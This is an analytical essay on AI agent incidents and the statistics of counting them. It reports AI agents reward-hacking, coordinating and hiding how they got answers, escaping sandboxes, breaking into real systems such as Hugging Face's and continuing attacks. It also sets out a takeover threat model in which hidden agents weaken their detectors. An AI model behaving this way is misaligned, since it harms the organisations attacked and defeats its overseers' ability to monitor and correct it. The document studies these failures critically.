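Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, drew a much larger conclusion in a personal essay. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (reported in Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). She was not sure the world would get another warning before it was too late.

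Cotra compared the July incident with the typical reward hack that was public six months earlier, in which one agent edited a test or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents worked for days on shared projects, handed unfinished work to successors, and tried to hide how they had obtained their answers. Cotra saw a large increase in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She argued that another increase of the same size could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thought they would probably be capable of this within about six months.

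The rest of the argument is a forecast that the hidden agents would weaken the systems meant to detect them and draw newer, more capable models into the operation. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its work to these models until the agents controlled the development of AI. Eventually, governments and armies that relied on AI would be vulnerable too. Cotra's six-month estimate is for when agents would become able to set up the hidden operation, and she did not predict a takeover by then.

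A weakness of the comparison at the start is that it sets the worst incident known in August against the typical one from six months before. The worst case tends to become more extreme when companies run more agents, even if each agent behaves as before. OpenAI launched tens of thousands at once and let some run for days, which accounts for part of the increase in scale. Two points also cannot establish a trend, and "50% of the way" requires a scale for measuring the remaining distance. Cotra said it felt that way, and the number is best read as an expression of alarm rather than an estimate.

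A more serious gap concerns the agents' goal. They were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. When Hugging Face cut off the agents that were still running, some noted that their access had gone and waited, or told the others that it no longer worked. Agents determined to keep their access would probably have behaved differently. Cotra accepted that the agents had not been trying hard to stay hidden from humans, but argued that they easily could have been if their aim had been to fool human investigators. She may be right, but what the agents would have done under other circumstances is one of the questions the inquiry left out.

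Engadget interpreted the incident more calmly, as a failure of safeguards in a research setting with limited protections rather than a sign that rogue agents are about to take over. Engadget is right about the safeguards, but their failure explains why the agents could attack Hugging Face, not why they tried. The research setting also offers little reassurance about Cotra's scenario, which begins with internal models running inside an AI company under weak supervision.

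The incident gives some support to the early steps of her argument. Agents organised inside a company for days, some gained administrator access to an internal system, and OpenAI had missed earlier signs of similar behaviour. The July evidence gives almost no support to the later steps, in which agents would have to keep a common purpose after their tasks ended and pass it on to models with different training. People who already found those later steps plausible have reason to worry more and sooner, but doubters have little reason to change their minds.

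### What would settle the matter

OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model, which suggests that the company could still run it. With enough containment to protect others, OpenAI could repeat the July test and change one condition at a time.

| Change to the July conditions | Explanation under test | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents only solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | Few agents look for ways to cheat |
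| Use a version without the persistence training | Training for persistence | More agents give up or report failure |
| Use a version without the cooperation training | Training to cooperate | Agents read the board but seldom help one another |
| Give each agent its own software store | Shared infrastructure | Agents may still cheat, but do so alone |
| Assign ordinary, solvable office work | General disposition to cheat | Agents still cheat and organise |

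The causes may work in combination, so the most promising changes would have to be tested together as well as separately. OpenAI would also need to repeat each version several times, with a fresh group of agents each time, because one early message can influence hundreds of them. The office-work test deserves priority because it comes closest to a least-likely case. If agents organised to cheat there, that would be much better evidence of a general disposition than another attack during a hacking test.

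OpenAI could make a smaller change that could be just as revealing, which is to give the agents a simple way to report a problem. Some of the few agents that thought about alerting a human saw no way to do it. If many agents used the new option, their silence in July would seem to have come less from loyalty to the group than from having no way to report.

Some of the evidence needs no new experiment. OpenAI could publish how many agents of each model it launched, how many had impossible tasks, and how many came across the board and left. It could also let outsiders examine the records from 13 to 19 July, when agents were inside its own systems. Cotra's inference would be much weaker if those agents were still trying to improve a test score, and considerably stronger if they were securing access that no task required.

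## What incident counts can show when reporting is selective

The Hugging Face attack became public because Hugging Face noticed intruders on its servers and OpenAI later disclosed that they were its agents. Many other episodes have stayed private. In *Scoop*, the Axios journalist Mills (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails, escaping sandboxes or hijacking websites. The total includes failed attempts and some tests in which the companies were trying to make models misbehave, and most of the cases had caused no known real-world harm.

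Even if only a tenth of these cases met a strict definition of an incident, that would be at least four times the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry. Outsiders can probably study only a small part of all incidents, and companies and journalists did not pick that part at random.

Mills also gives a rough denominator, saying that Anthropic and other companies each run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. But her description fits both 20,000 incidents in 900,000 runs, which is about 2%, and 90,000 in 200,000, which is 45%. Some of the incidents also happened outside tests. Anthropic's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is easier to interpret because the incidents and runs come from the same experiment. The model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. However, it could not complete its task in those runs without escaping, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

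### How an event becomes a record

An event enters a public database only if it occurs, somebody notices it, somebody who knows about it discloses it, and somebody collects the disclosure. The expected number of records is therefore a product:

records = uses × failures per use × share noticed × share of those disclosed × share of those collected

A change in any of these factors can look like a change in risk. The figures below are invented.

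| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the agent | 1 million | 3 million |
| Failures per use | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 150 |
| Share noticed | 30% | 60% |
| Share of those disclosed | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those collected | 50% | 50% |
| Records | 3 | 9 |

The number of records triples even though each use has become half as risky. Total failures rise by half, so a regulator who cares about total harm would have some reason to worry, but much less than if failures had tripled.

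Better monitoring increases the share of incidents that people notice. In September 2026 an OpenAI model in training got around network filters and contacted a public chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. A company without such a system might have had nothing to report. One discovery can also lead to others. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, which revealed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A graph of disclosures would place these cases in a wave that began in July, regardless of when they happened.

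Some kinds of failure are also easier to notice than others. Users usually find out that an agent has deleted their database, but they may never find out that it invented a figure in a long report. An incident database will therefore make agents look more prone to dramatic failures than they are.

Aviation shows how incentives affect disclosure. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets American pilots, controllers and mechanics report safety problems confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces flight rules, funds the system and gives people who report limited immunity from punishment. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule therefore has an extra reason to report it, although the FAA believes this motive has become less common. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, then the system's director, wrote that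 more than 70% of its 297,000 reports involved human error. The immunity may have raised that share. The figure may still be about right, since accident investigations also find a great deal of human error, but the reports alone could not establish that.

AI companies face nearly the opposite incentive, because a developer that looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes what it finds will seem to have worse models than a rival that does neither.

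The people who collect incident reports also distort the counts. According to the FAA's *Business Rules* for the aviation data, fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) database. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor with adding far more new incidents than anyone else, so a change in his workload could look like a change in AI safety.

### Delays and batches

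OpenAI took 84 days to tell the government agency Services Australia that OpenAI's agents had breached one of its websites, according to Tom's Hardware. Australia's prime minister revealed the breach in late September. The next day OpenAI confirmed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and had accessed US government websites. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had been slower than it would have liked. Asianet Newsable quotes him as saying that OpenAI had to search petabytes of activity logs and work with the organisations affected.

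Delays like these can create a trend where none exists. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month, of which 30 become public that month, 30 the next month, and 20 in each of the two months after that. At the end of September, a researcher who sorts incidents by when they happened will find 100 for June, 80 for July, 60 for August and 30 for September. Incidents will seem to have fallen by 70% between June and September, although the monthly number never changed. Sorting them by when they became public avoids this false decline, but then a company that releases three months of incidents in one week creates a false surge.

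Insurers have the same problem with accidents that customers have not yet reported. They use past reporting delays to estimate how many claims are still to come. A researcher could do this for AI incidents, but only if the pattern of delays stayed fairly stable. The scrutiny that followed the Hugging Face attack has probably changed it. The known delays are also too short on average, because they leave out every incident that is still secret.

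### Choosing cases by their outcome

Incident databases contain cases chosen because something went wrong. The political scientist Barbara Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), showed that choosing cases by their outcome can distort a study's conclusions. She retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and reached a different conclusion each time. In the invented comparison of deployments with broad and narrow write access, the failures alone likewise could not show whether broad access mattered.

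Selective reporting can also create associations between features of incidents. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks. They cause damage in 100, deceive the user in 100, and do both in 10, as expected if damage and deception were unrelated. A database that includes any event involving damage *or* deception will contain 190 events. All 90 events without deception involve damage, since they would not otherwise be included, but only 10 of the 100 events with deception do. Deception will therefore appear to protect users from damage. California's reporting rules could create a similar pattern, since they cover serious harm and also, under some conditions, deception without harm.

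Selection bias can also mislead researchers who want to explain only the incidents in front of them. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, calls one such danger "complexification based on extreme cases". The worst AI incidents may well be those in which several things went wrong at once. Someone who studies only these could conclude that failures always need many causes, when a single cause is enough for most of the smaller ones.

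Even a complete collection of failures would not give a failure rate without a count of the times nothing went wrong. NASA acknowledges in *ASRS*, which makes the case for confidential reporting, that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a representative sample" of the events they describe, although people sometimes treat them as one. The FAA likewise advises against using the reports to work out distributions or trends. These warnings apply to a system with hundreds of thousands of reports, so collecting more AI incidents in the same way would not solve the problem.

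### The registry's autonomy gradient

The Agent Incident Registry shows how convincing a false pattern can look even in a carefully built collection. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records, each supported by a source and a quotation. A second person checked every record but could see the first person's labels, so nobody knows how often two independent coders would agree. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

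How an event became public, which they call its disclosure class, turns out to be closely related to whether it harmed anyone.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Vulnerability disclosed by its finder or the vendor | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |

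In 336 of the records, the system was generative (such as a language model) and the agent itself acted. Kumar and colleagues sorted these records by the system's autonomy. An assistant responds to its user, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in EchoLeak. An approval-gated system asks before taking an important step. A semi-autonomous system takes several important steps within an assigned task, as Replit's agent did. A fully autonomous system acts in a continuing loop without a person approving each action.

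Harm occurred in 8% of the records for both assistants and approval-gated systems, 24% for semi-autonomous systems and 54% for fully autonomous ones. Because reporting is selective, this difference doesn't by itself establish that autonomy makes agents dangerous.

The types of disclosure in the records vary with how autonomous the system is. Most records about assistants come from people who found a vulnerability and published it before anyone was hurt. Most records about fully autonomous systems come from attacks and accidents, which people usually hear about because someone was hurt.

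To see how much this matters, one can keep each group's rate of harm within each class but give every group the same mix of classes, namely that of the whole catalogue. Attacks in the wild make up 22.6% of the catalogue, safety failures 18.9%, disclosed vulnerabilities 40.9% and demonstrations 17.7%. Fully autonomous systems did harm in 17 of 17 records in the first class, 13 of 16 in the second, 1 of 20 in the third and 1 of 6 in the fourth, so their reweighted share is:

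0.226 × 17/17 + 0.189 × 13/16 + 0.409 × 1/20 + 0.177 × 1/6 ≈ 0.43

The same calculation for the other groups gives the last row of this table.

| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| Realised harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Attacks in the wild and safety failures, as a share of records | 8% | 8% | 31% | 56% |
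| Realised harm after reweighting | 35% | 41% | 33% | 43% |

The gradient nearly vanishes because the share of records with harm closely follows the share that came from attacks and safety failures, as the middle rows show. Kumar and colleagues did a similar calculation on the full catalogue, which also includes robots and cases where the agent did not act, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%.

The reweighted figures are fragile because the approval-gated group contains only one attack in the wild and one safety failure, both harmful. If that attack had failed, the group's share would drop from 41% to 19%. Some of the gradient also remains among attacks in the wild, where all 17 records for fully autonomous systems involved harm, compared with 24 of 35 for semi-autonomous ones. If the records were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. Among safety failures,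 though, fully autonomous systems had a slightly lower share of harmful records.

This does not show that autonomy is harmless. Reweighting by disclosure class can hide a real danger as easily as it removes a false one, because a more dangerous system will cause more accidents and so have more records in the accident class. Kumar and colleagues warn that comparing records within a class is not a causal adjustment.

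| | Assistants | Autonomous agents, if equally dangerous | Autonomous agents, if five times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployments | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Harmful incidents | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Demonstrated vulnerabilities | 180 | 20 | 100 |
| Share of records with harm | 10% | 50% | 50% |

In both scenarios, the raw shares are 10% for assistants and 50% for autonomous agents, and reweighting removes the difference because every record in one class involves harm and no record in the other does. Neither calculation shows whether autonomous agents are five times as dangerous. Only the deployments row shows that, and the registry doesn't contain that information.

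The autonomy label may also add bias. Kumar and colleagues code how independently an agent acted in the event, regardless of the product's advertised maximum. If a user rejects an agent's request to delete a database, the event involves an approval step and no harm. If the same product had deleted the database without asking, it would probably be coded as more autonomous.

A few busy publishers also shape the totals. Of the 336 records, 75 come from a single security research website, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Without them, the overall share with harm rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources it reaches 40%. (Allowing for records that share a source also widens the 95% interval around the 24%, from 20–29% to 15–38%.)

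### What selected records can still show

Incident records can be useful even when reporting is selective. Selection changes how often a type of failure appears in the records, but an accurate description of a failure still shows that it can happen. Along with its warning about trends, the FAA advises that the reports can be very effective for identifying hazards.

One incident report can be enough to justify a warning, even if nobody knows how often the mistake occurs. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly done the same there. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA traces the idea of a national reporting system to the discovery of that earlier incident.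 AI companies that investigate incidents internally and publish late are in much the same position as United was.

Counts can also set a minimum. Pilots reported 34,404 cases of overshooting an assigned altitude between 1988 and 1994, so at least about that many probably happened, and that may be enough for a regulator to act. The minimum depends on the reports being accurate, and NASA does not verify most of them.

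For AI agents, incident records may be most useful for checking what existing tests leave out. The registry's 92 safety failures without an attacker include destructive commands and posts that nobody asked the agent to publish. *InjecAgent* tests only attacks, and it covers just three of the registry's twelve types of system, leaving out multi-agent systems and agents with stored memory, among others. To cover the missing failures, Kumar and colleagues suggest tests that vary an agent's workload, its permissions, the state of its environment and its chances to recover from an error. Selective reporting does not undermine this argument, because accurate examples are enough to show a gap. However, Kumar and colleagues say that their counts cannot settle how many tests each gap should get.

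Testers should consider a type of failure that appears in the records, but they can't rule out one that doesn't, because it may be rare, hard to notice or embarrassing to disclose.

Counts can sometimes also support comparisons, if a researcher can put an upper limit on how much reporting differs. Suppose one coding agent has 20 times as many recorded data deletions per session as another, and an audit suggests that the first agent's failures are at most four times as likely to become public. The first agent would still delete data at least five times as often per session. Researchers currently lack both the session counts and such an audit.

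### What mandatory reporting and usage data would settle

A duty to report serious incidents would mainly fix selective reporting at the disclosure step, because developers could no longer choose which ones to publish. A reporting deadline would also limit delays and batching. The duty would not help with incidents that nobody notices, and it might discourage companies from looking for them.

Mandatory reports may also be less informative. Reynard argued that mandatory systems can produce more data of lower quality, because people simply fill in the form and worry about how the authorities will use their answers, while volunteers often want to explain what went wrong. The FAA recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA, which has no such power, to run the voluntary system. NASA treats the two kinds of reporting as complementary, and AI governance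 could use both, with simple, standard fields in mandatory reports for counting incidents and confidential reports for learning how failures happen.

Usage data would supply the denominator, but a denominator is useful only if researchers also measure failures consistently. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), NASA surveyed pilots about how many flights and hours they had flown and how many safety events they had experienced, so that researchers could calculate rates. The National Academies found serious problems with the survey. NASA had not investigated the bias from pilots it could not find or who did not respond. Some questions described events vaguely, and others asked for information that pilots could not have had without an analysis after the flight.

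AI developers could do better than a survey, because they can store sessions and have outsiders review a random sample. If the reviewers read 10,000 sessions and found five in which an agent had destroyed data, they could estimate the rate at 1 in 2,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 in 6,000 to 1 in 900. They could also check how many of the five the developer's monitors had caught, which would give a first idea of the share that goes unnoticed. For rarer failures, they would need to sample more heavily from risky sessions, such as those in which an agent used a delete command, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

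The overlap between public incident databases is a poor basis for estimating how many incidents occurred. Ecologists sometimes estimate an animal population's size from the overlap between two independent catches. If one database contained 200 incidents and another 150, with 100 in common, the same method would give a total of 200 × 150 ÷ 100, or 300. But famous incidents tend to enter every database, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. For a similar reason, Kumar and colleagues reject using their 115 duplicates to estimate how many events they missed.

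To settle the question about autonomy, developers would have to publish the number of sessions at each level of autonomy, the permissions and kinds of task involved, and every harmful incident they or the reviewers found. Fully autonomous agents may do more harm per session simply because people give them riskier work. If they still did more harm on similar tasks with similar permissions, the registry's raw percentages would have matched the direction of the real difference only by luck.

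## How to count incidents that are not independent

Even if developers published every harmful incident and every session, researchers would still be far too confident in their results if they counted related incidents as separate tests of a theory. For example, ten agents may delete ten databases because all ten run the same model, or because one supplier sold ten companies the same faulty tool.

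In anthropology, the problem of counting cases that are not independent is called Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in about 350 societies, which found that some customs occurred together more often than chance would predict. For instance, husbands tended to avoid their wives' parents in societies where couples lived with the wife's family. Tylor took such patterns as evidence that one custom led to the other. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If ten neighbouring peoples had inherited both customs from common ancestors, Tylor had counted the same case ten times.

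Two incidents are independent if, given the theory being tested, knowing about one doesn't help predict the other. For example, if broad access makes agents delete data, agents with broad access will tend to fail in similar ways, and the similarity is evidence for the theory. But if the agents all run the same model, they may fail in similar ways even if broad access makes no difference. Independence therefore also depends on the theory. Two failures of one model can be separate tests of a claim about that model, but they are hardly separate tests of a claim about AI models in general.

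### How incidents come to depend on one another

Dependence is easiest to recognise when several reports describe the same event. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used a copy of the AI Incident Database with 3,805 reports of 815 incidents, nearly five per incident. Matching reports to events takes some care because reports of the same event can give different figures. After a robot punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse, one headline reported that 54 workers had received treatment and another that 24 had gone to hospital. The database's editors match reports by hand, and Russo and colleagues built software that ranks the most likely matches for them.

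Deciding where one incident ends and the next begins is hard. Sidhu and colleagues list two open problems: whether to count repeats of the same failure as one incident or many, and how to count harm that one model causes across many separate deployments. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three databases to collect 1,331 incidents involving children, and excluded duplicates. They still list "platform-level non-independence" as a threat to their conclusions, since one popular chatbot or image generator can produce many separate incidents. They report only counts and do not test hypotheses. This is a sensible response, but it leaves open which patterns would hold on other platforms.

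Incidents also depend on each other when they involve the same model or training method. Copies of a model share all its weaknesses, and a developer's next model may inherit some of them through similar training. In METR's catalogue, 13 of the 44 incidents involve Anthropic's Mythos Preview, so those 13 are mostly evidence about one model, even if the tasks were very different.

Agents can influence one another too. Many of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face did so after reading messages from agents that had already joined. Their decisions are evidence about how readily such agents follow others, but add little evidence that an agent would start an attack.

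Published failures can also end up in training data. Anthropic has released a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5 uploads malicious software to a public package library. If another company's model learned from that transcript and later did the same thing in a test, the second incident would be partly a copy of the first. Developers could also use the transcript to teach models what to avoid, which would make similar incidents less likely. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either effect, because they seldom know what is in a developer's training data.

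### Four companies and one contractor

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. The tests had a contractor in common, Irregular, which evaluates models' hacking abilities before release, so the disclosures may not be independent evidence of a pattern across the industry.

The link is best documented for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the internet from Irregular's test environment, or while interacting with it, and broke into three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and said the same partner had built all four evaluations.

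*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson said a misconfiguration by the contractor Irregular had let one of Meta's models onto the internet. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* quotes Irregular as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

The evidence linking Google's incident to the others comes mainly from Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Heather Adkins, a Google vice president, who referred only to "our training partner". An Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the same security issues had led to Gemini's breaches and to those at other companies. This is good evidence because Irregular had little reason to accept responsibility for a breach that happened elsewhere.

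| Developer | Incidents disclosed | Source of the link to Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 (7 runs, 4 models) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 1, separate from the Hugging Face attack | Irregular |
| Meta | 1 | Meta and Irregular |
| Google | 3 | Irregular |

NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks* likewise reports that Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four companies were part of the same issue.

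A researcher could therefore report a count of nine by incident, four by developer or one by contractor. Counting runs would give more than nine, since Anthropic's four incidents alone spanned seven runs. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) combines Anthropic's first three incidents into a single record.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues for the lowest count. It traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario and says that the later announcements were "not materially separate incidents". Irregular has a reason to prefer a count of one mistake over nine, and Anthropic's account conflicts with the single-scenario claim. In one of Anthropic's exercises, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. In another, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. In a third, Claude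 failed to reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others before breaking into one.

The shared name also appears in the accounts of OpenAI's and Google's incidents. Irregular says that different models attacked the same real domain, so some of the announcements may concern the same victim. All nine incidents share a contractor and unintended internet access, but only some share a scenario.

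Whether nine is far too high a count depends on the theory being tested. For the theory that AI companies' test environments are insecure, the nine incidents should count as little more than one case. The Hugging Face attack is a second case because OpenAI's agents escaped from a different environment through a previously unknown flaw.

A theory about how models behave once they can reach real systems needs more than one case. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and kept attacking, while Adkins said that Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents. When Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents as a simulated exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer Claude models in roughly 30%. This difference suggests that the environment doesn't fully explain how the models behaved.

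### Whether different developers' models fail independently

Even without a common contractor, four developers might not provide four independent cases, because their models could share weaknesses. The largest study of this question so far, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary mistakes in the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. It looked at questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, since two good models will agree on most questions by being right.

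On the first set, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have agreed a third of the time. On the second set, such pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers, so models may be becoming less independent as they improve.

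The comparison with random choice makes the agreement look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If three-quarters of all wrong answers to a typical question went to one option, and the rest split evenly between the other two, models with nothing else in common would agree about 59% of the time. So the 60% doesn't establish that the models inherited their mistakes from a common source, though somebody who has seen one model's mistake can often predict another's.

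*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives an even higher figure, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But it calculates each error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast, so a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. Two people who independently answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

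Other results point to partial dependence. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of models in which problems they solved. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by different models tend to fail on the same inputs, and that this tendency is stronger for programs written by the same model. It also found that stronger models fail in more distinct ways, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Two programs can fail on the same input with different wrong results, which Kim and colleagues would not count as agreement.

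*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how varied a group of models is. That seems right, but none of its experiments measured misconduct by agents. Wang and colleagues came closer with tests built from reported incidents. Harm depended far more on the test than on the model, so the five models mostly failed on the same tests. A harmful session with a second model on the same test was therefore weaker evidence than a harmful session on a new test would have been.

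Correlated errors also affect incident research, because researchers increasingly use language models to code reports and read transcripts. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The problem was worse for models from the same developer. Agreement between two language models on the cause of an incident is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who worked separately, unless someone has checked both models against known answers.

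### The arithmetic of dependent evidence

Suppose ten incidents each have a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that each is twice as probable under some theory as under its rival. If they are independent, the ratios multiply:

2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2¹⁰ = 1,024

Suppose ten incidents are each twice as likely under a theory as under its rival. If the incidents are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply to 1,024, and a sceptic who began with odds of 100 to 1 against the theory should now think it about ten times more probable than its rival. But if the last nine incidents are copies of the first, they would have followed from it whichever explanation is true. Each of those nine then has a ratio of 1, so the combined ratio is only 2, and the sceptic should still hold odds of 50 to 1 against the theory.

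Most real cases lie between these extremes. The general rule is to ask how probable each incident was *given the incidents already counted*:

total ratio = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first × ratio for the third, given the first two × …

If each of the nine later incidents had a ratio of 1.1 on this basis, the combined ratio would be 2 × 1.1⁹, or about 4.7. These numbers are invented, but they show how much weaker the evidence from repeated incidents can be when the incidents are not independent.

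Survey statisticians handle the same problem with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the dependent ones. For *n* cases in groups of equal size *m*, where *r* is the correlation between two cases in the same group:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If *r* is 0, every case counts in full. If *r* is 1, each group counts as one case. The table applies the formula to 700 agents, about the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face.

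| How the 700 agents are grouped | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group of 700 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10 groups of 70 | 89 | 20 | 11 |
| 100 groups of 7 | 438 | 175 | 109 |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces 700 agents on one message board to about 10 independent cases. Adding more agents to the board would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation, and that limit is 10 here. Ten separate boards with 70 agents each would provide nearly nine times as many independent cases as one board with 700, so a repeat of the July test would need several fresh groups.

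By the same formula, the correlations between models in *The ORCA Benchmark* suggest that five models' results on one problem carry about as much information about the general failure rate as 1.4 to 2 results on separate problems.

Nobody knows the value of *r* for the Hugging Face attack, and it can't be estimated from that attack alone. Estimating a correlation within groups requires measuring how much groups differ, and there was only one group. Nearly all the agents that had been on the board for some hours joined in. Each may have been strongly inclined to attack, or they may have influenced one another to join. Distinguishing these explanations would require data from other groups.

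The formula also applies to estimates of an average, such as the share of agents that would join an attack. It is only a rough guide for adjusting likelihood ratios, but it guards against extreme overconfidence. Treating the 700 decisions as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by a number with 211 digits. Evidence from one week in July cannot justify that much confidence in any theory of AI behaviour.

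### The Agent Incident Registry's wider interval

In the Agent Incident Registry, 81 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted (24%) involved realised harm. If the records were independent, the 95% interval would run from 20% to 29%. But they are not independent, because some publishers account for many records, and a publisher's specialty affects how many of its records involve harm. For example, 75 of the records came from a security research website that specialises in demonstrating vulnerabilities, and most of those involved no realised harm.

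Kumar and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole publishers instead of single records. They drew publishers at random, with replacement, took all the records of each, and calculated the share with realised harm. They repeated this 10,000 times. The share is higher in the samples that leave out the large website, about a third of the total, and lower in those that include it two or more times. The resulting interval is 15% to 38%.

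The wider interval implies a rough effective sample size. It spans 23 percentage points instead of 9, so it is about 2.6 times as wide. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, which means that the records carry about 1/6.5 as much information as independent ones would:

336 ÷ 2.6² ≈ 50

So for estimating this share, the 336 records provide about as much information as 50 independent ones. The figure would be different for another question, such as how often coding agents appear in the records, because publishers might be more or less alike in that respect.

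Even 50 may be too high a count of independent incidents. Kumar and colleagues point out that records from different publishers can still come from the same attack campaign or research programme, so resampling publishers accounts for only one kind of dependence. They refuse to report any significance test that treats the records as independent. The wider interval also does not correct for selective reporting, because it describes uncertainty only within the events that became public.

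### What researchers can do about dependence

The first step is to merge duplicate reports, which works well when everyone agrees on what the event was. The registry also gives a malicious campaign a single record, regardless of how many downloads or victims it had. It records a vulnerability and its later exploitation separately only if the exploitation has its own source and raises a separate question about harm. These rules prevent a single campaign from dominating the totals, but they also give a campaign with thousands of victims the same weight as a minor accident.

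Merging incidents because they seem to have the same cause also assumes what the study should test, and it removes the repetitions that would have shown how common that cause is. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every event as a separate record with fields for the developer, model, test environment and contractor. They can then group the records differently for each theory. For example, they could group the 2026 breaches by contractor to study test security, or by model to study recklessness.

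Resampling by group needs a fair number of groups. With only four developers, the possible resamples are so few and so lopsided that the resulting interval means little. Most of the evidence about misconduct by advanced models comes from about four companies, so for many theories no statistical correction will produce a trustworthy interval. A researcher may do better to report each developer's results separately so that readers can see how much they differ.

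Another check is to leave out one source at a time. If a pattern disappears without Anthropic's incidents, it may reflect something about Anthropic's models or its willingness to publish. But this check can miss an effect that several sources share. When Kumar and colleagues removed each of the ten largest publishers in turn, the share of records with realised harm stayed between 23% and 31%, but it rose to 40% when they removed all ten together.

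Leave-one-out analysis also fails if the researcher leaves out the wrong factor. Removing any one of the four developers from the 2026 breaches would leave incidents at the other three, so the pattern would look robust, but removing Irregular would eliminate all nine breaches. A researcher who did this analysis in early August could not have known that Google's breaches belonged to the same group, because Google had not yet disclosed them.

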